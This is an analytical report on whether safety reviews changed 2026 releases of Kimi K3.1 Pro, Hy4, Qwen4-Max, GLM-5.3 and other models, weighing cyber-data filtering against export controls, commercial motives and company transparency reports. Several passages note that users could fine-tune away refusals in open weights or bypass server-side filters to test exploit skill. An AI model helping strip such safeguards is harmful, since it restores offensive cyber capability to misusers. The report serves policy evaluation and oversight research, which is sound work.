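Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November, and Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that they became available that day. IT之家 dates the release to 5 November, probably because of the time difference.

The twelve days between the hosted launch and the release of the weights are not evidence of a safety hold. Moonshot had staged Kimi K3 in almost the same way in July, with a gap of up to eleven days. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) attributed that gap to the need to align technical details with the companies and volunteers who run and maintain the software.

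Users might be able to restore some of what Moonshot removed. According to Metro Libre, the licence lets them modify and fine-tune the model, and its two special conditions concern large commercial users. GLM-5.3 shows how much exploit skill a developer can add through post-training alone. Infobae notes that the South China Morning Post has doubted, for a similar reason, that the effects of data filtering can last in open models. The main obstacle is hardware. IT之家 puts the full weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, which is too large for ordinary home computers but not for a well-funded group.

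The evidence for a changed release is stronger for K3.1 Pro than for the other three models because Moonshot published a baseline as well as a result. The change also has a specific safety reason. But Moonshot attributes the measures to the company as a whole and has not named a safety body, so the case stops at the third step. Outside confirmation would require Moonshot to let an independent group test the unfiltered version, which it could do without publishing the weights.

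### Hy4

Tencent restricted Hy4's cybersecurity training to defensive uses. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, it filtered out material on exploit development, reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code) and penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放* reported that Tencent's filter kept material on repairing flaws and on writing proofs of concept, which are small programs that trigger a flaw to prove it is real. Proofs of concept help defenders, but they can also be a first step towards a working attack. Z.ai rewarded its model for finding flaws, and the model also became much better at exploiting them. The material Tencent kept might have a similar effect.

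Tencent said it filtered the data used to train Hy4. Ding and Anderson write that Tencent "reduced cyber functions" before releasing the model, which could instead suggest that staff removed abilities from a finished model. Tencent has not published a score for a version trained without the filter, so outsiders cannot tell how much the filter reduced the model's abilities, if at all.

Outsiders could make a rough comparison between the preview and final versions of Hy4, since both are free to download. TechNode reported that Tencent released the preview on 28 August and published its weights the same day. Tencent greatly expanded the training between the two versions, so a difference in exploit scores alone would be weak evidence of the filter's effect. But if the final version were better at ordinary coding and worse at exploits, the filter would be the obvious explanation. If it were better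 at both, the filter's effect would remain unclear, because the preview might have had the same filter.

Hy4 is the only one of the four models whose developer has named the groups that examined it. Tencent said an audit by Xuanwu and Keen, two of its security laboratories, found no obvious risk from offensive capabilities. The laboratories fit the definition of a safety body, at least for Hy4, because Tencent had asked them to judge the model's risks.

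Xuanwu and Keen audited Hy4, but an audit is not a release decision. They reported no problem that would have required a change, and the filtering must have taken place before they could examine the trained model. The same specialists may have advised Tencent earlier on what to filter. That advice would have influenced Hy4 more than the audit did, but Tencent has not said whether they gave any.

The release schedule is also suggestive but inconclusive. Tencent released the preview's weights immediately, but released the final version's weights sixteen days after the hosted launch. At that launch, Tencent said it would pursue more responsible open-sourcing, with particular attention to cyber and biological risks, according to IT之家's *腾讯混元 Hy4 正式版发布，号称首次跻身最强开源模型之列、为真实生产力而生*.

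Tencent announced its specialists' favourable conclusion on the day of the hosted launch, according to Sunil and Baptista in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. By then, it had also concluded that the model could not make harmful biological experiments meaningfully easier. The later release of the weights therefore does not show that Tencent was waiting for its specialists to finish. Tencent may have used the time between the two releases for further tests, for the system card it published with the weights, or for work with the developers of software for running the model.

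Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, shared its security staff's concern about these risks. He said at an event in Hong Kong that month that the cyber ability of models, and soon their biological ability, would reach a level where they could do real harm. If senior technical managers already held this view, they might have ordered the filtering without pressure from a safety body.

Tencent's explanation reaches the third step, but the only evidence that the filter changed the model is the company's own statement. On the fourth step, Tencent has named who checked Hy4 but not who decided on the filter or approved the weights.

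### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba's account of Qwen4-Max is similar to Tencent's but gives outsiders less to check. According to ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, the company said it had removed data intended to strengthen the model's ability to attack and kept data on detecting, verifying and fixing vulnerabilities. It also added post-training measures to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

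Filtering training data is meant to keep a model from learning certain information. Post-training against misuse usually teaches a model to refuse or deflect a request even when it could answer, so a user who gets around the refusals may still obtain the information. Alibaba has not made clear how much of the chemical and biological risk it tried to reduce by each method.

Alibaba's "internal experts" reviewed the model and concluded that it had become substantially better at cyber-defence and significantly safer against offensive use. The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức reported that internal evaluations also found no evidence that the model would greatly increase a user's ability to carry out dangerous tasks. Neither account gives a test score, a pass mark or the experts' names.

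The experts might have belonged to Alibaba's technology ethics committee or reported to it, but they could just as easily have been engineers on the Qwen team. Even if the committee did carry out the review, Alibaba describes a favourable verdict on a model it then launched and mentions no changes that the reviewers requested.

Alibaba's claim about filtering would also be harder for outsiders to test because the company offers Qwen4-Max only as a hosted service. If a researcher asked the model to write an exploit and it failed, it might lack the skill, it might have learned to refuse, or a separate filter on Alibaba's servers might have blocked the request. With downloadable weights, the researcher could run the model without the server's filter and try to train away the refusals, which would give a much better idea of whether it has the skill.

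It is a little surprising that Alibaba filtered the data, since a hosted model needs this safeguard less than a downloadable one does. One possible reason is that Alibaba plans to release smaller Qwen4 models as open weights. The effects of the filtering would carry over to those models if they were trained on the same data as Qwen4-Max or on its answers. This is speculation, but an exploit test on the smaller models would give some evidence for or against it.

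Alibaba also withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, which is a more visible restriction than the filtering but has an obvious commercial explanation too. The filtering alone puts Alibaba on the third step, though the safety reason for it is fairly general. All the evidence that the model changed comes from Alibaba, and there is no evidence of who made the decision.

### Training decisions and release decisions

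Data filtering complicates the question of who altered a release, because it is over before a committee sees the finished model. One could argue that Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba altered no releases, because they chose their training data, as every developer does, and released the resulting models.

That seems too strict, because a reduction in capability alters a release whenever it happens, and a developer that plans to publish the weights has good reason to act during training. Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that filtering strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness, though it cannot eliminate the risk.

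Moonshot's wording supports the broader view. The company changed its training to meet an aim about which weights it would release, so in this case a rule about releases seems to have shaped a decision about data.

Knowing the order of events would help explain how the rule operated. If Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro without a filter, disliked the test results and then trained it again, somebody rejected a model that was otherwise ready. No such rejection was needed if Moonshot filtered the data from the start and trained the unfiltered version as a comparison. The News International's account, in which Moonshot discovered the cyber material during development, fits the second sequence somewhat better but does not rule out the first.

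Ding and Anderson present the reduced models as following a government proposal to restrict exports of AI tools for cyberattacks. The commerce ministry published that proposal on 16 October, eight days before Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro. Unless Moonshot knew about it in advance, the proposal probably came too late to prompt a change in the model's training data.

A safety body that only approves or rejects finished models would have no part in data filtering. The people who assemble the data, and any safety staff who advise them, influence that stage. So even if outsiders verified Moonshot's two scores, they would learn very little about whether Moonshot has a committee that can stop a release.

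Z.ai held GLM-5.3 after finishing the model but before publishing its weights, which is when a safety committee would act. Whether anything changed is harder to tell here than in the other cases, because Z.ai released the weights roughly when it had promised to and has not published a comparison of the model before and after the review.

### Earlier cases and models withheld outright

Wagner's remark in August is the best available evidence on whether there were earlier cases. It does not cover unexplained delays or unannounced data filtering.

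In August, Chinese labs were generally making their models more capable. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that they were training their open-weight models to be better at cyber tasks while some American labs slowed their releases. Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba announced their filters within about three months. They may have changed their approach, or they may have started to publicise filtering they were already doing.

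None of the four cases resembles OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Ding and Anderson mention no Chinese model that a developer finished and then withheld entirely for safety reasons. The closest case in their report is Qwen4-Max, which customers can use but not download.

Outsiders would at least have noticed such a decision, because Z.ai announced a release date for GLM-5.3's weights before it had finished its tests. If the model had failed them badly enough, Z.ai would have had to miss that date, publish a weaker model or release the weights anyway.

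## Delays and restrictions with other possible causes

If Z.ai had missed its August date for releasing GLM-5.3's weights, a failed safety test would have been only one possible explanation. Z.ai was also selling access to the model, which could have given it a commercial reason to delay, and earlier that summer it had attended meetings at which officials discussed limiting foreign access to advanced Chinese models.

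An American case shows how easily the cause of a restriction can be misread. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Someone who saw only the outage might have concluded that Anthropic's safety staff had found a dangerous flaw.

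### The draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern solar power and biomedicine. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the draft would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

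Draft changes to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports would ban exports of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. In an explanation reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry says attackers could use such tools against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems.

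The draft would also restrict the core technology of large models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes three thresholds, and a model that meets any one of them would be covered:

- Its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten in public evaluations of, for example, overall performance, usage, training efficiency or safety.

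The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the first threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed the second by 20 October. The third could apply to almost any prominent model. A developer could even bring its model under export control by making it one of the ten safest in the world.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) gives a narrower reading, in which the draft would cover a large model only if its developer had also trained it on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could harm national security or social stability. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat such data as a separate ground for control. Their reading is probably better, since they work through the draft's individual criteria. Under that reading, the draft would cover Kimi K3 regardless of the data Moonshot trained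 it on.

Under the draft, the ministry counts installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad as an export, but not letting foreign customers use it through an API, an app or a website. Publishing weights would qualify for an automatic licence, which the ministry says would come almost as soon as the company applied.

A developer has a modest regulatory reason to keep its weights private, because a purely hosted model needs no export procedure. Outsiders would see only that the weights had not been released, and the company could truthfully say it had also considered safety.

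The draft could also speed up a release. ChinaTalk points out that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain, so developers have an incentive to publish large models before the final rule takes effect. A company that held back its weights in autumn 2026 therefore had some reason to publish them quickly instead, although the promise of automatic licences weakens that reason.

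### The registration duty

Under the announcement, companies must immediately start registering with the commerce ministry before they export any of the listed technologies. This requirement applies until the revised catalogue is in force and covers exports that had already begun. ChinaTalk found no precedent for it in earlier revisions of the catalogue.

The duty covers licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights as an example. Companies must judge for themselves whether the duty applies to them. The ministry's form also includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing.

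On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration and the steps for open-sourcing their models and licensing them abroad. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) and The Standard both describe this as approval. That is probably too strong, because according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, registration is a different system from licensing, and the ministry uses it to learn about planned exports and guard against risks.

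It is also unclear what DeepSeek and MiniMax registered. Exame (2026) notes that the state-media account does not identify model versions, destination countries or individual documents. MiniMax said on 23 October that its registration covered some recently released and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*.

DeepSeek's registration is a little puzzling because none of its released models had reached 2 trillion parameters. V4 has 1.6 trillion, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). DeepSeek may have registered a larger, unreleased model or one that met the top-ten test, or it may have registered as a precaution.

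At most six days passed between the ministries' announcement and the report that both companies had finished registering. If other companies can register as quickly, the duty to register could explain a delay of days, but not one of several months. The two cases may not be typical. The CCTV-affiliated account cited them to reassure people that Chinese AI remained open for export, so it had little reason to mention a company that was still waiting.

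Moonshot AI published the weights of K3.1 Pro in early November, less than two weeks after the hosted launch and while the registration duty was in force. Registration may have taken up some of that time. But Moonshot had already planned a similar gap for Kimi K3 in July, before the duty existed, so registration isn't needed to explain the wait.

DeepSeek's December policy requires its ethics committee to approve the weights of its riskier models, and the company may also have to register them with the ministry. If the weights of a future model come out late, either step could be the reason.

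### Could the draft explain the cyber filters?

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro eight days after the ministries published the draft, too soon for its publication to have caused the data filtering. Moonshot had to remove the cyber material before the relevant training, carry out that training on a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and test the result. It also had to produce a similar version without the risk-reduction measures for comparison. In eight days Moonshot could have added a filter to its hosted service or postponed the launch, but it could hardly have repeated months of training.

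The same argument is weaker for the other two filtered models. Tencent's Hy4 launched 19 days after the draft, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max launched 31 days after it. A month might be enough to change a late stage of training, but it is a short time to rebuild a flagship model's training data.

If the government did prompt Moonshot's filter, it must have done so before 16 October. The commerce ministry was already talking to other developers by then. In early July The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that its officials had spent a month meeting technology companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. They discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open, including unreleased ones. Later that month, The Business Times' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the ministry had asked the same three companies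 about limiting foreign downloads of their models' weights.

Later official accounts also describe early consultation. The commerce ministry said it had listened to major companies before publishing the draft. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026), Yuyuan Tantian dated the start of the work to the first half of 2026. It also quoted two Beijing lawyers who compared the published text with a version from a few months earlier. At least some people outside the ministries had therefore seen a draft well before October. A company that learned of its contents in the summer would have had time to change how it trained a model for autumn release.

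This explanation for K3.1 Pro has two problems. The press accounts of the summer meetings do not name Moonshot among the participants, although "major companies" could well include it. They also describe concerns about foreign downloads, theft of technology, foreign funding and acquisitions, but neither account mentions a ban on AI tools for cyberattacks. The lawyers said that some of the AI controls had kept changing as the industry developed, so the cyber items could have been in the earlier version or added late.

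In July, officials' worries about cyberattacks could even have encouraged developers to build models with stronger hacking abilities. The Straits Times reported that the authorities feared Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, said publicly that China needed its own Mythos. A developer who heard both might have concluded that Beijing welcomed cyber ability at home but did not want foreigners to download it. Adding a filter to an open-weight model would be a sensible response.

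The draft's text also suggests a possible motive. Automatic licences presumably apply only to restricted technology, since a company cannot get a licence for a banned export. A developer of an open-weight model that was very good at writing malicious code would therefore want to keep it clearly outside the banned category. The size of that risk is uncertain, because Jincheng Tongda & Neal connect the ban to uses involving highly sensitive systems, such as critical infrastructure and core government networks, and a general coding model might never have fallen under it.

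Alibaba says it filtered the data for Qwen4-Max, even though it offers the model only as a hosted service, which the ministry does not intend to treat as an export of the model. Export rules alone are therefore a poor explanation for the filter, unless Alibaba wanted the same data for models it planned to publish or install abroad.

The timing of GLM-5.3's delay is more suggestive of government influence. Z.ai took part in the talks with the ministry and, about a month after the press first reported them, became the first Chinese developer known to have given a safety reason for delaying weights. Officials may have asked it to be careful. But The Straits Times also reported that any restrictions might apply only to future models, which would have given Z.ai a reason to publish GLM-5.3 quickly. Z.ai said the model's cyber ability had grown faster than it expected, which would explain a short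 delay at least as well as a request from officials would.

Government pressure continued after the draft. Ding and Anderson report that in early November China's top economic planner said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers. An official there said the country intended to build security measures into the development process. These statements came too late to explain how Moonshot had trained K3.1 Pro, but developers of models released in 2027 will have had plenty of time to respond.

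The draft will also make later claims about data filtering harder to interpret. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, it would ban the export of models trained on "core data", the most protected legal category, and restrict the export of those trained on important data, with some exceptions. One exception requires, among other conditions, that important data make up no more than 0.1% of the total. A company might therefore filter its training data to protect state information, and a brief statement that it had "filtered sensitive data" would not show which kind of danger it was trying to prevent.

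### Content tests before launch

Chinese chatbots already had to pass a government-mandated test before public launch. Rules that took effect in November 2025 require companies to check that at least 96% of their training material is "safe", according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by 24.kg, a Kyrgyz news site. Before launch, a chatbot must also refuse at least 95% of the test prompts that officials consider likely to produce unacceptable answers. Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draw up the rules.

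Unsafe material includes content about subverting state power, violence, discrimination and the unlawful use of people's images. This idea of safety is more political and much broader than the one in the Seoul commitments. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a company can use the same term for an exploit-writing test and a censorship test.

Suppose a developer tried 1,000 such prompts and its new chatbot refused 940, ten short of the pass mark. The company would have to train it further before launch, and outsiders might see a delay of some weeks. If the company later said it had needed more time for safety work, this would be true, and its safety team might even have ordered the extra training. But the government would have set the pass mark, and the questions the chatbot failed might have been about politics.

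None of the delays in the previous section is known to have been caused by a chatbot failing a political test. Such a delay would probably leave no public trace, because a company has little to gain by announcing the failure.

These rules also mean that Chinese developers were already checking their training data before any of them announced a cyber filter. The categories that 24.kg lists do not include material on cyberattacks, so the rules don't explain why Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba removed it. But the rules may help explain why the three companies chose filtering, since the companies presumably already had staff and software for it.

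### Alibaba's closed flagships

Alibaba's decision not to publish the weights of Qwen4-Max is the best example of a restriction with a commercial explanation. Alibaba was withholding the weights of its most capable models well before it announced safety measures for Qwen4-Max.

According to *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026), Qwen3-Max, launched in September 2025, was the first major Alibaba model released without open weights. Every later frontier release up to April 2026 was also available only through Alibaba's API. The company said it would continue to publish models in "developer-friendly sizes" and reserve the strongest versions for paying customers.

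The change also affected video and image generators. Alibaba had published the weights of versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its video generator, WAN, but offered version 2.5 only through its cloud. More than 100 developers endorsed a public request for information about the missing weights, but Alibaba had not released them by April. It did the same with an image-generation upgrade that spring. Video and image generators carry risks, such as faked footage of real people, but they do not help users write exploits. A cyber-safety policy therefore would not explain why Alibaba closed all of these products within a few months.

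A wish to sell cloud services would explain why Alibaba releases open models but keeps its flagship closed. The company aims to reach $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years, which requires growth of more than 40% a year. Open models attract developers who later need Alibaba's servers, and the closed flagship gives those developers a product to pay for.

The closed weights of Qwen4-Max are weak evidence of a safety decision. Judging by the practice Jordamøn describes, Alibaba would probably have kept them private even if its internal experts had found no danger.

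ChinaTalk's list of Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters includes both Qwen 3.8 Max and a model called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Alibaba's downloadable models typically have the parameter count in their names, so Alibaba may have published the weights of this one. If it did, it had briefly returned to releasing very large models openly, and its decision to close Qwen4-Max a little later would need explaining. The draft export controls and Alibaba's safety concerns would then both be more plausible causes than they are now.

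Developers can also restrict a model's commercial use through its licence. The newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported that Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July as promised, but under a restrictive licence. The special conditions in K3.1 Pro's licence apply to large commercial users, which suggests that Moonshot wanted a share of their revenue. A safety condition would more likely depend on how users apply the model than on how large they are.

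### The late arrival of DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek V4 seems to have come out later than the industry expected, and the best-documented explanation involves chips. According to a February Reuters report carried by Business Day (2026), people expected the model around Lunar New Year (17 February). DeepSeek published the model card in April.

AI developers usually give chipmakers early access to a major model so that it will run efficiently on their processors. Two sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a head start of several weeks but had not given Nvidia or AMD access. Reuters could not determine why.

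If DeepSeek wanted V4 to run well on Huawei's chips from the first day, it had to wait for Huawei's engineers to finish their work. Ben Bajarin, who heads the research firm Creative Strategies, said AI coding tools had shortened this kind of work from months to weeks. Several weeks of it could explain much of a two-month gap, but may not explain all of it. Bajarin also thought the decision was probably part of a wider government strategy to put American hardware at a disadvantage in China.

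A senior American official alleged that DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia's most advanced chips, apparently in breach of US export controls, and might try to remove technical signs of this before release. Removing them could also cause a delay. But the claim came from a government in a trade dispute with China, and DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

DeepSeek may not have delayed V4 at all, since Business Day does not trace the expected date to a company announcement. The case therefore barely reaches the second step of evidence, a visible change to a release. It does not reach the third, because DeepSeek is not known to have given a safety reason. If there was a delay, an internal reviewer may have asked for more time, or engineers may have needed it to speed up the code.

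### Pressure from other governments and from the public

Moonshot was under foreign scrutiny for months before it launched K3.1 Pro. In July the British and American government institutes that test AI models assessed the cyber abilities of K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the open weights as not yet released and due by 27 July. Moonshot published them on schedule, so the assessment did not visibly delay K3.

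The assessment may have affected the next model, K3.1 Pro, which launched about three months later. That would be long enough to filter data for further training. Moonshot also had a reason to appear responsible in Washington, because American officials had accused it of building K3 by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) and had threatened investigations and sanctions. The Chinese government rejected the charge, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

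If the foreign tests led Moonshot to filter its data, the company still changed K3.1 Pro for safety reasons, but the prompt came from outside the company. An internal safety team may have read the assessment and argued for the filter, or the chief executive may have read about the assessment in the news. In its stated reason, reported in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, Moonshot refers only to the frontier of cyber capability, not to foreign tests or Chinese regulation.

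ByteDance restricted its video generator Seedance 2.0 after pressure from the film industry. After its launch in February 2026, users made clips with famous actors and film characters. Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, other Hollywood organisations protested, and ByteDance promised stronger safeguards against the unauthorised use of intellectual property and people's likenesses. ByteDance imposed the restrictions itself, but under threat of legal action. The order of events suggests that its lawyers had at least as much influence as any safety team.

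None of the ten developers in the Gulf and South Korea is publicly known to have postponed a named model and given safety as the reason. They may have delayed models without announcing it. If a South Korean developer did, the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, would be an obvious alternative explanation.

### Documents that could separate the causes

Ordinary company records would help settle the cause of each delay or restriction. Their dates matter most because they would show whether a decision came before or after the event that might have prompted it.

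| Case | Stated reason | Rival cause | Document that would help decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3: weights about two weeks after the hosted launch | Safety tests and stronger safeguards | Early access for paying users; talks with the commerce ministry | The release plan from before the tests, and the record of who cleared the weights |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro: cyber material removed | Not extending the frontier of cyber capability | An early version of the export controls; foreign tests of Kimi K3 | The first instruction to filter the data, with its date, author and reasons |
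| Hy4: cyber training limited to defence | Reducing the risk of misuse | Consultation on the export controls | The data plan for Hy4, and any earlier advice from Tencent's security laboratories |
| Qwen4-Max: weights not published | Safety reasons for the filter, but none known for the closed weights | Sales of cloud access | The minutes of the decision on the weights, or a business plan that already assumed they would stay private |
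| DeepSeek V4: later than expected | None known | Work on Chinese chips | The internal schedule, with the reason for each postponement |
| Seedance 2.0: stronger safeguards | Protecting intellectual property and likenesses | Legal threats from film studios | The internal order to add the safeguards, set beside the date of Disney's letter |
| Future open weights from DeepSeek or MiniMax, if late | Not yet known | The registration duty | The ministry's registration record, set beside the date of any internal approval |

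## What company and summit reports say about safety reviews

The internal plans and minutes that would show whether safety bodies changed these releases are private. The closest public evidence is what developers publish about their own safety reviews in transparency and ethics reports and at the AI summits in Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026).

Company and summit reports can contain two kinds of figures. Activity figures count what staff did, such as how many people they trained or prompts they tested. Outcome figures count how many projects the reviewers changed, delayed or refused. Outcome figures are more useful here, because a committee that met twelve times in a year may have approved everything it saw. If a company reported that its committee reviewed 50 models, required changes to ten and refused two, outsiders would at least know how often it intervened. They would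 need the total as well as the refusals, because two refusals among 5,000 small internal tools would mean much less than two among 50 models.

It also matters whether the reviewers examined a general-purpose model or an application built on it, such as a search feature or a customer-service chatbot. Reviewers can make an application safer by adding a warning or a filter without changing the underlying model, but anyone who downloads that model's weights gets no benefit from the addition.

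### Who can stop a project at G42

G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), published in October of that year, describes four groups with a role in reviewing AI:

- The Executive Council sets the strategy, with authority from G42's chief executive.
- The Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee evaluates and approves uses of AI that are high-risk, sensitive or based on frontier models. It seems to be the Frontier AI Governance Board under a new name.
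- The Review Committee evaluates AI products and systems for all the companies in the group. It can recommend changes, request more safeguards or, "in extreme cases", halt a project.
- The Responsible AI Team runs the process from day to day.

Staff assess each project twice. Before development starts, they consider what the system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. The Review Committee examines the result and passes frontier models and sensitive uses on to the frontier committee. If either committee finds the risk too high, the developers must work with the Responsible AI Team to reduce it. If they can't, the project does not go ahead.

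The second assessment takes place between development and launch. Staff are supposed to attack the system to find weaknesses, compare its performance across user groups and check that someone will monitor it. The developers may launch only when the relevant committee is satisfied.

This is a clearer power than the one in the summary of G42's safety framework, where the board only "oversees" safety protocols. When G42 announced the framework in February 2025, it named four people at the head of the board: Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer; the head of technology risk; the general counsel; and the head of responsible AI. None of them had a product or sales title. DeepSeek's committee, by contrast, includes product staff, and its members are not publicly known.

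A year later, *UAE and India deepen tech ties with Responsible AI agreement* (Essaid, 2026) gave Jackson's title as group chief AI officer. If he still led the committee then, he may have had some responsibility for getting AI into use as well as for reviewing it.

G42 is less clear about who makes the final decision. Both committees approve projects, but G42 also assigns sign-off to the Responsible AI Team. A chart of the process shows a required sign-off before launch but not who gives it. If G42 held back a frontier model, it could therefore attribute the decision to the committee, the team or both.

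A business leader who expects to depart from the policy can also ask for approval in advance, and G42 handles the request through its general risk-management process. Most companies need a procedure like this because a strict rule will occasionally produce a silly result, but it could also allow a manager to launch something that the reviewers dislike. G42 does not report how many exceptions managers requested and received, which would be very useful for judging the policy's outcomes.

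### What G42 counts

G42 reports that 92% of its full-time employees have completed basic training in AI risks, ethics and the EU's AI Act. It lists 23 initiatives for putting its principles into practice and says "many" are under way. It has a checklist of more than 40 questions for AI that it buys from other companies. It also reports that 97% of participants in a training and data-annotation programme are women.

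There is no figure for how many models or projects the committees assessed, changed, delayed or halted. G42 doesn't describe any case in which it held back a model, even without naming the model.

The company should be able to produce these figures, and someone with access to its records could probably count the stopped projects in a few hours. It has set up a repository that tracks every model from the design phase onwards, including updates, tests and risk assessments. A second repository holds all the risk assessments so that the Responsible AI Team can look for patterns across models.

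G42's report may lack counts simply because there was little to count. The model repository was new in October 2025, and the Executive Council had its terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests that it had not yet done much. G42 said it would update the report every year, and the same gap would be harder to excuse in a second edition.

G42 requires both automated and manual red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, and plans to cover more languages and cultural contexts. Its account gives no results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the attacks found anything serious or what the developers did about it.

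G42 describes one tool that could alter a release directly. Its "flow-down requirements" are conditions it passes on to organisations that acquire its models. They can limit what a customer uses a model for, or require the customer to tell people they are talking to an AI. A limit on use would count as restricted access, but a disclosure requirement probably would not. G42 gives a hypothetical example of the requirements and does not name a model to which it has applied them.

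### The promised external reviews

When G42 announced its framework, it said the transparency report would share "key safety insights and risk assessments". The October report explains how staff carry out risk assessments but does not include any. It still describes the annual external audits in the future tense.

A copy of G42's *Publications* page from February 2026 lists four documents, including the framework and the transparency report, but no external review. Web and news searches found neither a 2026 transparency report nor an audit. G42 may still have kept its promise to have the reviews, since it could have done so without publishing them. It also mentions a Responsible AI Compendium, which isn't on the February list and could contain examples of its decisions.

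G42 is not unusual in this respect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks and found that independent oversight was largely absent. Seven of the twelve scored 0% for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also 0%. G42 scored 25% on that measure because its framework mentions a similar role without describing it in detail, and Anthropic scored highest, at 75%. The scores are based on what the companies wrote down, so a company with good auditors would still score badly if its framework said little about them.

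G42 also set up the Responsible AI Future Foundation in Abu Dhabi with Microsoft and MBZUAI, and describes it as independent of its founders. The foundation's stated work is research, improving industry practice and including regions such as the Global South. It does not include approving its founders' models.

### LG's count of risks

LG AI Research's figures are closer to outcomes. Its *LG Accountability Report on AI Ethics 2025* (2026) says staff carried out ethical impact assessments on about 60 projects in 2025 and identified 219 potential risks. IEEE's *LG AI Research’s 2025 Ethical Priorities* adds that LG closed about 82% of them, which would be roughly 180, and linked the rest to future projects.

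(IEEE, an engineering association, is summarising LG's own report here. LG also acts as an authorised assessor in IEEE's AI ethics certification programme, so this is not independent confirmation.)

The previous report had similar totals. Asia Business Daily's *LG Presents AI Technology Enhancing Data Reliability at 'Paris AI Summit'* reports 229 risks across 70 projects and says the assessments were mandatory for all the institute's research projects. That is about 3.3 risks per project, compared with about 3.7 in 2025. The rise could mean riskier projects, more careful reviewers or a longer list of risks to check for.

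A closed risk is evidence that somebody did something, but a team might close one by removing part of a dataset, adding a filter, rewriting a notice to users or concluding that the danger was acceptable. Only some of these would alter a release. LG could also have reached the same total by closing three risks in every project, or by closing many in a few projects and none in the others.

The 40 or so open risks may be more informative than the closed ones. If LG carried them over to future projects, some of the original projects presumably finished with a known risk still open, which would mean that an open risk does not automatically stop a project at LG. That would not necessarily be reckless, since the risk may have been small or the project may never have reached the public. A list of the open risks and what happened to each project would show which risks LG considers serious enough to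 stop a project.

Very few of the 60 projects can have been flagship models. LG's timeline lists two releases in its main EXAONE series in 2025, EXAONE Deep in March and EXAONE 4.0 in July, followed by K-EXAONE in January 2026. Most of the 219 risks must therefore have come from other research, so outsiders can learn little from the totals about what reviewers did to the EXAONE models that LG publishes for download.

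LG makes a more direct claim about those models. In 2025 it set up an AI Safety Task Force of specialists in ethics, policy, model research, guardrails and service planning. LG says their collaboration led to "meaningful improvements" in the safety of both the EXAONE model and ChatEXAONE, a service built on it. LG is therefore claiming that a named safety body changed a general-purpose model for safety reasons, which covers all three claims that outsiders would like to establish.

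The statement is too general to check. LG's headline safety result, K-EXAONE's score of 96.1% on a test covering 2,260 risk items, describes only the finished model. If LG also published the score of a version from before the task force's work, as Moonshot did with its unfiltered model, outsiders could estimate the change. They would still have to work out how much of it was due to the task force, because the group includes people who build the models and might have made the same improvements anyway.

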